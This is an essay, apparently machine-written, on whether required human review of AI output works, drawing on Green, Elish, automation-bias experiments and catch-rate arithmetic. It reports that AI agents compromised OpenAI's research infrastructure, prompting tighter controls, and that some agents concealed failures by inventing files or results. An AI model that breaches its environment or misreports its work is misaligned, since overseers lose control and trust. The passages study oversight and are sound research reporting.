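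Better systems may also be able to do more damage, which is a separate problem for the view that human review is temporary. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also expanded its monitoring and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. The error rate p may have been falling, but the loss L from a serious error had grown, and a larger L lowers the break-even error rate. OpenAI increased oversight as its systems became more capable, although it did so by controlling the agents' environment, which did not depend on a person reading each output.

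### Whether the limits will last

People who think human review is temporary reply that others have been announcing the limits of AI for years and that the limits keep moving. They have some good examples. Early in 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. In January 2026, Fortune judged this largely true of Anthropic, but did not claim the same for the industry as a whole. Agents' success rates also rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty, according to OpenAI's figures.

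Kirgis and colleagues also provide an example, although it runs somewhat counter to their other results. Before the experiment, they surveyed collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents resolved every technical obstacle except one bug. The team plans to repeat the study with newer models, and a rejection in 2026 is weak evidence about what agents will be able to do in 2028. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A September report in Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could choose its own research questions and need less supervision.

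The reply is persuasive for engineering but much less so for judgement, where Karpathy's stale joke is a small example of a limit that has lasted through years of rapid progress elsewhere. Forecasts by people who build these systems also warrant some scepticism. Munis (2026), in *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'*, reported Cherny's suggestion that the job title of software engineer could disappear by the end of 2026. Even if it did, somebody might still be checking the code under another title.

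Whether human review is temporary depends largely on whether judgement can be measured. The agents in the Kirgis study had access to AI reviewers, and the one built into their own system never accepted a draft. It also raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. If such a reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train agents against its verdicts, and progress might be quick. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether this reviewer could do so, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

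Amodei has since described a future in which people still have a good deal to do. In May 2026, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands until it is all that people do (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so the adjustment could be much rougher. If the remaining part of a support worker's job is judging hardship claims and difficult visa cases, she could spend more of her day on review than she does now, even years after people stop checking routine replies about matters such as the library's opening hours.

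## The case that required human review gives false assurance

People who hold the permanent and temporary views disagree about how long human review should last, but most of them assume that it works. People who hold the false-assurance view think that a required reviewer often fails to stop bad outputs, and that her presence makes an institution more willing to use a system it should have fixed or rejected. They want institutions to stop treating her as proof that a system is safe, though few of them would simply remove her.

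### Two flaws in the policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents, including laws, official guidance, court rulings and vendors' manuals. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction or decision, so his criticism applies to review and approval but largely not to audits.

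Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the EU's data protection law does. Another fourteen stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and the remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green thinks none of these approaches reliably protects anyone. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". The freedom to overrule an algorithm helps only if officials use it well, and he cites evidence that they often don't. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate, while American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. None of the seven documents that call for meaningful involvement defines it. They suggest explaining the algorithm to its reviewer, but in some studies explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

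Most of this research concerns scores and predictions, so reviewers could catch errors in generated text at a different rate. Green's more general reason for pessimism is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

The other flaw follows from the failure of review. If officials believe that a reviewer will catch errors, they have less reason to ask whether the system is good enough to use. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of future arrest, when sentencing. The court knew about concerns over errors and bias, required a written list of them to accompany the scores, and otherwise relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial court would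 have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular. If a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to a judge. If it may change one, the court should have asked whether COMPAS was accurate and fair enough for that use.

Review can also shift blame onto a system's users. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and a detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigation was poor, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

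In these examples, courts, officials and vendors point to a human reviewer when someone questions a system. Supporting the charge of false assurance would take evidence that someone would have rejected the system if no reviewer had been available, and the examples don't provide it.

### Proof before use

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a system before using it for important decisions. He does not want to ban all algorithms or to let agencies run them unsupervised.

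The agency first asks whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would prohibit police facial recognition, for instance, however accurate it became. That judgement rests on his view of surveillance and would stand even if reviewers were excellent. For other uses, he considers how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
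|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mainly or wholly decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that they can. Developers would run experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job, and the agency would keep monitoring them after launch. Until it has such evidence, everyone should assume that the proposed oversight does not work. Finally, the agency must publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

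A university that followed this plan would test its support desk before launch, perhaps by slipping wrong visa deadlines into drafts and counting how many the staff noticed. It would probably automate replies about opening hours and leave hardship decisions to people.

The plan suits a risk score better than a chatbot. Testers can compare a risk score with actual arrests, but a chatbot's replies have no single right answer, and its supplier may replace the model after the tests. The agency that wants the system also produces most of the evidence for it. Even so, it seems right to place the burden of proof on the institution, because if it can't show that its reviewers catch errors, it has little basis for telling the public that they do.

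### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term for people who take the kind of blame that fell on the Detroit detective. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation because the nearest person takes the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the reactor's water level and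 had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that the reactor had too much water and turned off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described wider problems at the plant but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their actions in isolation, because managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe and engineers had designed a control room that misled the operators.

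She finds a similar pattern in aviation, where it comes partly from how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. A chatbot's warning to check its answers divides blame in a similar way. The supplier has given notice, so any error that gets through looks like the user's mistake.

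Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses while the display indicated that the machine had delivered no dose. The manufacturer got the blame. Elish notes that the technicians had no sign of the malfunction except their patients' pain, and that investigators had months to find the cause before the public heard about it. Someone who reviews generated text has a weaker defence than those technicians, because the wrong sentence was on her screen. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters for AI, gives the example of a nurse who gets the blame for not noticing that a chatbot has recommended medicines that patients should not take together.

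Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that people may not correct those perceptions on their own. Participants oversaw an AI while a support system limited them to six, four, two or one possible intervention. The limit did not change how responsible they judged the AI and its developer to be, even when it left them no choice.

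### Why agents make oversight harder

Green and Elish wrote before AI agents were common, and Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that agents make the problem worse. Someone using an agent wants the task finished but is also responsible for stopping the agent if necessary. To do that well, she would have to follow its reasoning, tool choices and exchanges with other software, which appear faster than she can read. The agent's own report may not help, since some agents have concealed failures by inventing files or results. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

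The paper's central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person watching a system that rarely needs help gets little practice at the work and has little reason to stay alert, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. The paper's evidence for this loss of skill is uneven, ranging from decades of research on automation to early findings about brain activity in people writing essays and an anonymous Reddit post.

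Mitchell and colleagues add a less familiar worry about training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, the developer counts this as a success, and training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next user examines the plan even less closely. This cycle could happen without anyone intending it, but it is still a hypothesis. Related findings support it, such as users' preference for models that agree with them, but the whole cycle has not been measured.

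The proposed remedies are for developers and organisations. Developers could make users record their own judgement before they see the agent's, require explicit verification before steps with serious consequences, present related changes together, and automate checks that need no judgement. Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and drop output targets that penalise careful reading. The person who approves an output should not benefit from its approval.

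Organisations could also plant known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output. A reviewer who misses them may need a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance, and that users may dislike systems that slow them down. Most of these measures raise c, the cost of each check, so an organisation that adopted them would have to review fewer outputs and choose them more carefully.

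Mitchell and colleagues argue that people will not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, they say, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as it goes, and agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. They also say that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances in alignment that would make oversight unnecessary. They add that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. That is convincing for a general-purpose agent, but much less so for a narrow task with a measurable result.

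### Rebuild review, or move responsibility

People who think required review gives false assurance disagree about what to do next. Some want to make the reviewer effective. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that rules require a demonstrated ability to override a system, not just a reviewer's presence. Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that "human-in-the-loop" is a "meaningless phrase" unless a named person has the authority to object without penalty.

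Others would shift responsibility from the reviewer toward whoever built or deployed the system. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls for strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove fault, and would place all responsibility on the people who configure an agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers a reviewer who handles 300 of an agent's proposals a day. It treats her approvals as evidence of badly designed oversight and recommends correcting the agent's planning, where the error began. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviews it.

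Moving responsibility could create a new crumple zone if "the people who configure an agent" turns out to mean a junior administrator who filled in a settings page. The responsible party needs to be the organisation, or someone in it with the power to withdraw the system. Green would still hold reviewers accountable to some degree, depending on whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to succeed.

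The two approaches are compatible, and some researchers want both. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and make separate recommendations for builders and deployers. In a talk of the same name, Singh argues that oversight should not burden individual users and that institutions should provide training, rights to audit agents, and real authority to pause or redirect them. A firm that had to pay for every harmful output would at least have a reason to find out whether its reviewers were effective.

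### Whether imperfect review is better than none

Defenders of review can reply that a reviewer who misses most errors still catches some. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a preprint that criticises how the EU's AI Act conceives of oversight, still calls it "a necessary safeguard". Review may also make the people who set up a system more careful, if they know that a colleague will read its output. But they might be less careful if they expect her to catch their mistakes. Green cites research in which automation weakened operators' sense of responsibility.

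The reply is correct about any given system, provided that the reviewer doesn't introduce more errors than she removes. The false-assurance view, however, also concerns which system the institution chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university would not launch an unreviewed support system until its error rate fell to 5%, but will launch one with a 10% error rate if an employee approves each reply. She catches 40% of the errors and never spoils a good reply. In 1,000 replies she removes 40 errors out of 100, which looks like a success. But 60 students still get a wrong answer, compared with 50 if the university had waited for the better system. Ignoring false corrections, the requirement for review leads to more errors whenever

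p (with a reviewer) × (1 − d) > p (without one)

If the reviewer catches 40% of errors, more errors reach students than would without review once the reviewer's presence leads the university to accept an error rate more than two-thirds higher than it would otherwise tolerate. This comparison leaves out the benefit of launching sooner, which may be large if students currently wait weeks for a reply.

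Settling the dispute would therefore take two kinds of measurement. Researchers could plant errors to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch in their normal working conditions, provided they include serious, plausible errors as well as typos. The effect on institutions is harder to measure, but experiments could help. Researchers could give managers the same test results for an AI system, tell half of them that an employee will check every output, and ask all of them whether they would buy the system. A similar experiment could test deterrence by telling only some of the people who configure a system that somebody will read its output, and comparing the two groups' error rates before any review takes place.

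## How often people catch AI errors, and what raises the rate

In 1993, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers operate a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. The volunteers overlooked many more of these failures when the system's reliability was constant than when it varied. Volunteers did much better when watching the gauges was their only task, but few people who review AI output have only one task. In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later research and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

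Research on visual search gives another reason to expect reviewers to miss errors. People looking for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. After hundreds of harmless suitcases, they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they raise the alarm. The earlier arithmetic included a similar assumption, that the catch rate d falls along with the error rate p. If d does fall, review loses value faster than it would from the falling error rate alone. The false-correction rate f may also fall, since a reviewer who wants stronger evidence will leave more good replies alone. But finding a wrong deadline in a paragraph is quite different from finding a knife in an X-ray, so it is uncertain how much of the effect carries over to reading.

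Several recent experiments give a rough idea of d itself, in radiology, general medicine, programming and logic puzzles.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

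| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to a catch rate, because a radiologist who gives the correct category despite a wrong suggestion has caught the error. The rate more than doubled with experience, but the most experienced group, who averaged over 15 years in practice, still got more than half of these cases wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports only five people in that group, so their 45.5% is a rough figure.

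The middle column gives a rough false-correction rate. Even when the suggestion was correct, the radiologists chose a different category almost one time in five. At those rates, the very experienced group would remove more errors than it added only if the system was wrong in more than about 28% of cases. Some of these disagreements may have been between neighbouring categories, so counting every one as a spoiled result would be unfair.

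*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, accepts the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not as a measure of how large the effect is in practice. The AI system was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment also compared only right and wrong suggestions, with no readings done without AI. Some of the 60-point gap among the inexperienced radiologists could therefore come from right suggestions helping them rather than wrong ones misleading them.

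A smaller study that Sánchez discusses did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI failed to mark when reading alone, and 39% when using the AI. This is an error of omission, like that of the support-desk employee who doesn't look for a welfare problem because no flag appeared. Eye tracking showed that the readers looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study is limited by its small number of readers and a test set with an unusually large number of AI errors.

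Experience may sometimes fully protect people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with an AI system that sometimes marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated these cases as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune, and the mammogram results suggest that they aren't. Still, both experiments give an organisation a reason to assign its more experienced staff to review where it can.

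Sánchez describes another experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels. The problem may therefore be partly how people take advice when they are unsure, in which case replacing the AI's draft with a colleague's would not remove it.

### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

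Radiologists in these experiments received a category or a mark on an image. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested written advice from a chatbot in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

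In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other doctors then scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in.

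The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors in the second group reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where their advice was flawed.

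That looks much better than the radiologists' performance, but it overstates how often the doctors caught an error. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the bad advice. The cases also differed, and a written case may give a doctor more grounds for disputing the advice than a mammogram does.

Sánchez points out that the trial can't show that AI training is ineffective, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. The course may have helped a good deal and still left the doctors vulnerable. The trial does show that bad advice can still do harm after a 20-hour course.

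### Programmers and tests that pass

The experiment closest to everyday review of generative AI is reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In it, 36 people with at least basic Python skills used an AI agent to write code for six short programming tasks. Each solution had to pass automatic checks before the participant could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

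The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent error, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Reviewers resolved 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high for missed errors as for resolved ones, so a manager would learn little by asking them how sure they were.

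Inattention explains only part of this. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks, but much of it could not have exposed the error. In one task, the program had to total a member's approved charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or trying a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

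Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt failed. In 23 cases, participants checked the work in a generic way, such as by asking the agent to look over its own work. In 40, they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the error. Five times, the participant did not understand the evidence on the screen, and four times the participant recognised the error but failed to fix it. The remaining 26 succeeded, and participants reached two more successes in other ways.

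A support employee, too, can review a reply carefully without verifying it. She will look up the visa deadline only if she doubts it or follows a rule to check every deadline.

The share of silent errors that participants resolved rose with programming skill, from 17% for self-described beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

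The 39% average depends on which errors were included, since participants resolved 8% of the errors in one task and 75% in another. The tasks were also short exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered.

### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own. They distinguish it from using a tool for part of a task, such as a calculator for the arithmetic, while still thinking about the problem.

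The experiments used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

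People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. A fairer comparison is with the group who worked alone, who solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and correct advice raised it by about 25. Both figures include puzzles for which people didn't consult the chatbot, so the effect was probably larger when they did.

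Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, from 65% to 77%, even though half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased. In a second experiment, half of the participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often (72% of the time) as those with unlimited time (75%). Haste is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people deferred to it.

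Shaw and Nave explain these results with a theory that treats AI as a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. The results do not depend on that theory. A participant who had always found chatbots good at simple sums might reasonably trust this one, and nothing in the first two experiments showed that it was wrong half the time.

### What helps reviewers

**Warning lights.** Qazi's team also tested a remedy in a trial reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. As a nudge, one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average of judgements by three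 language models from different families.

In a randomised trial, doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is direct evidence that a simple signal can help, though the true benefit could be small. The score measures the quality of a doctor's reasoning, so it can't be read as a catch rate. The benefit presumably also depends on whether the three models detect a bad recommendation. If they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and may check it less carefully than she would without the light.

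**Deciding first.** Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To trust or to think*, tested this as one of three designs meant to make people think before accepting AI advice. Taken together, the designs made people rely less on wrong advice than they did when shown the advice and an explanation from the start. But people rated the most effective designs worst, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe a similar rule for supervising trainee doctors, who must give their own reasoning before seeing the AI's recommendation.

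People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may still change it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

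This remedy suits some outputs better than others. The support-desk employee can easily choose a category for a student's message before she sees the AI's choice, but if she has to write her own reply first, there is little point in having the AI draft one. As a compromise, she could note the facts the reply must contain, such as the deadline and the correct office, before she sees the draft. That seems sensible but would need its own trial.

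Liu and colleagues, like Green, report that explanations of an AI's output can increase people's trust in wrong advice. They add that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias. This may be because, as Sánchez notes, many explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction. They don't reproduce how the system reached the prediction, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. A persuasive explanation may therefore raise trust without making errors easier to spot.

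A chatbot's explanation is usually just more text from the same model. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the chatbot gave a short rationale with every wrong answer, and people still followed four out of five of those answers. Because every wrong answer came with a rationale, the experiment can't show whether the rationales made people more likely to follow them.

Explanations are more promising when they make an output easier to check. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. A link to the official page lets the employee check the 14 March visa deadline in seconds, whereas three fluent sentences about why that is the deadline don't help her verify it. The link only helps if she clicks it and the page supports the reply's claim.

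**Pay and feedback.** Shaw and Nave's third experiment produced the largest improvement in this group of studies. They recruited 450 people online, offered some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told those same people after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers when they consulted it, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92% compared with 88%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad.

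Bad advice still made these participants less accurate. They solved 64% of the puzzles they did without the chatbot, but only 46% of those for which it had a wrong answer. The experiment combined the payments with the feedback, so it can't show which mattered more. Most employers could reward careful review in some way. Immediate feedback is harder to provide because someone must already know the right answer, and a desk that knew it for every reply would not need a reviewer.

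**Planted errors.** Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors, called canaries. This avoids the problem because the organisation can tell reviewers at once whether they caught them. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. None of the experiments here tested planted errors as a remedy in an office, but *Looks Fine to Me* comes fairly close.

After their first three tasks, the programmers saw which of their solutions had failed. They then resolved 18 of 35 silent errors, up from 10 of 36. They recognised the errors more often when they checked, though they did not check more often. One participant said that the results "made me think there might be a trap". Practice may explain part of the improvement, since no group did the second set of tasks without seeing the results first.

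Any extra alertness may fade quickly. When a silent error came in the task right after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came between the two, they resolved it in 1 of 11, though that figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants resolved silent errors at nearly the same rate before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If larger studies confirm it, planting an occasional error would do little to help people catch errors in the many replies that follow.

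Planting errors frequently could still be worthwhile. In the earlier example with invented numbers, reviewers caught 40% of errors when 10% of replies were wrong, but only 20% when 1% were. Suppose 1% of the support desk's replies are wrong, so a batch of 1,000 contains 10 errors. The desk can raise the share of wrong replies to 10% by adding 100 that it knows are wrong. If the reviewer's catch rate then rises to 40%, she catches 4 real errors instead of 2. She has 1,100 replies to read instead of 1,000, but she reads only 275 for each real error she catches, down from 500.

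But the benefit disappears if her new suspicion leads her to spoil just two more of the 990 good replies. The desk's software also has to hold back every planted reply she approves, or students will receive the planted errors.

### Error rates in the laboratory and at work

Researchers need many errors to measure a catch rate, so the AI in these experiments is wrong far more often than a system people would keep using.

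| Experiment | AI outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues (after the first ten cases) | 30% | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 67%, half of them silent | 39% of the silent errors |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About 50% | At most 20% when people consulted the chatbot |

Studies of screening have a similar problem even before the AI makes a mistake. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists found about five or six cancers per 1,000 women. Reading mammograms with the expectation that half will show cancer is a different task from routine screening, where a reader may not see a cancer all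 day.

The research on complacency and rare targets suggests that people will catch a smaller share of AI errors at work than in the laboratory. The share could instead be higher, because staff know their own field, may care about the student or patient concerned, and may have more time than participants in an experiment. Many real errors are also easier to see than the serious, plausible ones that researchers tend to plant.

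The high error rates may distort the results less than they appear to, because participants often had no way of knowing about them. Shaw and Nave's first group received no feedback, and their confidence stayed high even as the chatbot repeatedly gave wrong answers. A reviewer at work is in a similar position when errors are silent, because nobody has pointed them out. Her vigilance probably depends more on what she believes the error rate to be than on the true rate. If so, the experiments without feedback are a better guide to ordinary review than their error rates suggest, and the higher catch rates after feedback show what people can do once they know that the system fails.

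Direct evidence from real work is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real medical consultations that compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they showed no significant difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers took this as strong evidence that doctors were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote.

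The trial shows that people at work don't always absorb an AI's suggestions as readily as participants in laboratory experiments do. But it doesn't measure how often people catch errors, because doctors who read the chatbot's material critically and doctors who never read it could produce the same notes.

The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that a reviewer catches most silent errors, but very little basis for estimating a particular reviewer's catch rate. An organisation would have to measure that itself. Estimating the rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 known errors. If 1% of replies are wrong, the support desk would have to independently verify about 10,000 replies to find 100 errors, but it could plant 100 realistic errors in an afternoon.

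## Whether a person and an AI together beat the AI alone

As the earlier arithmetic showed, false corrections can outweigh the errors that a reviewer catches. A single formula covers both effects. An output is correct after review if it was right and she left it alone, or if it was wrong and she fixed it. In terms of the error rate p, the catch rate d and the false-correction rate f, accuracy after review is

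(1 − p)(1 − f) + pd

Suppose the support desk's AI system gets 10% of its replies wrong, and the reviewer fixes 40% of the wrong replies but spoils 6% of the right ones. In 1,000 replies she fixes 40 and spoils 54, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.6%.

Accuracy before review is 1 − p. Subtracting that from the formula leaves pd − (1 − p)f, so review raises accuracy only if

pd > (1 − p)f

In other words, the ratio of d to f must be greater than the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones. This condition is harder to meet as the AI improves. The table, again with invented numbers, shows the largest share of right outputs that a reviewer who catches 40% of errors can spoil before she does more harm than good.

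| Error rate before review | Right outputs for each wrong one | Highest f at which review still breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.04% |

The formula counts all errors equally, though. A reviewer who fixes 40 wrong visa deadlines but introduces 54 mistakes about opening hours has lowered accuracy, yet she has still helped the students because the visa deadlines matter more to them.

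### What the pooled experiments found

Few experiments report d and f, but many compare people, AI and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

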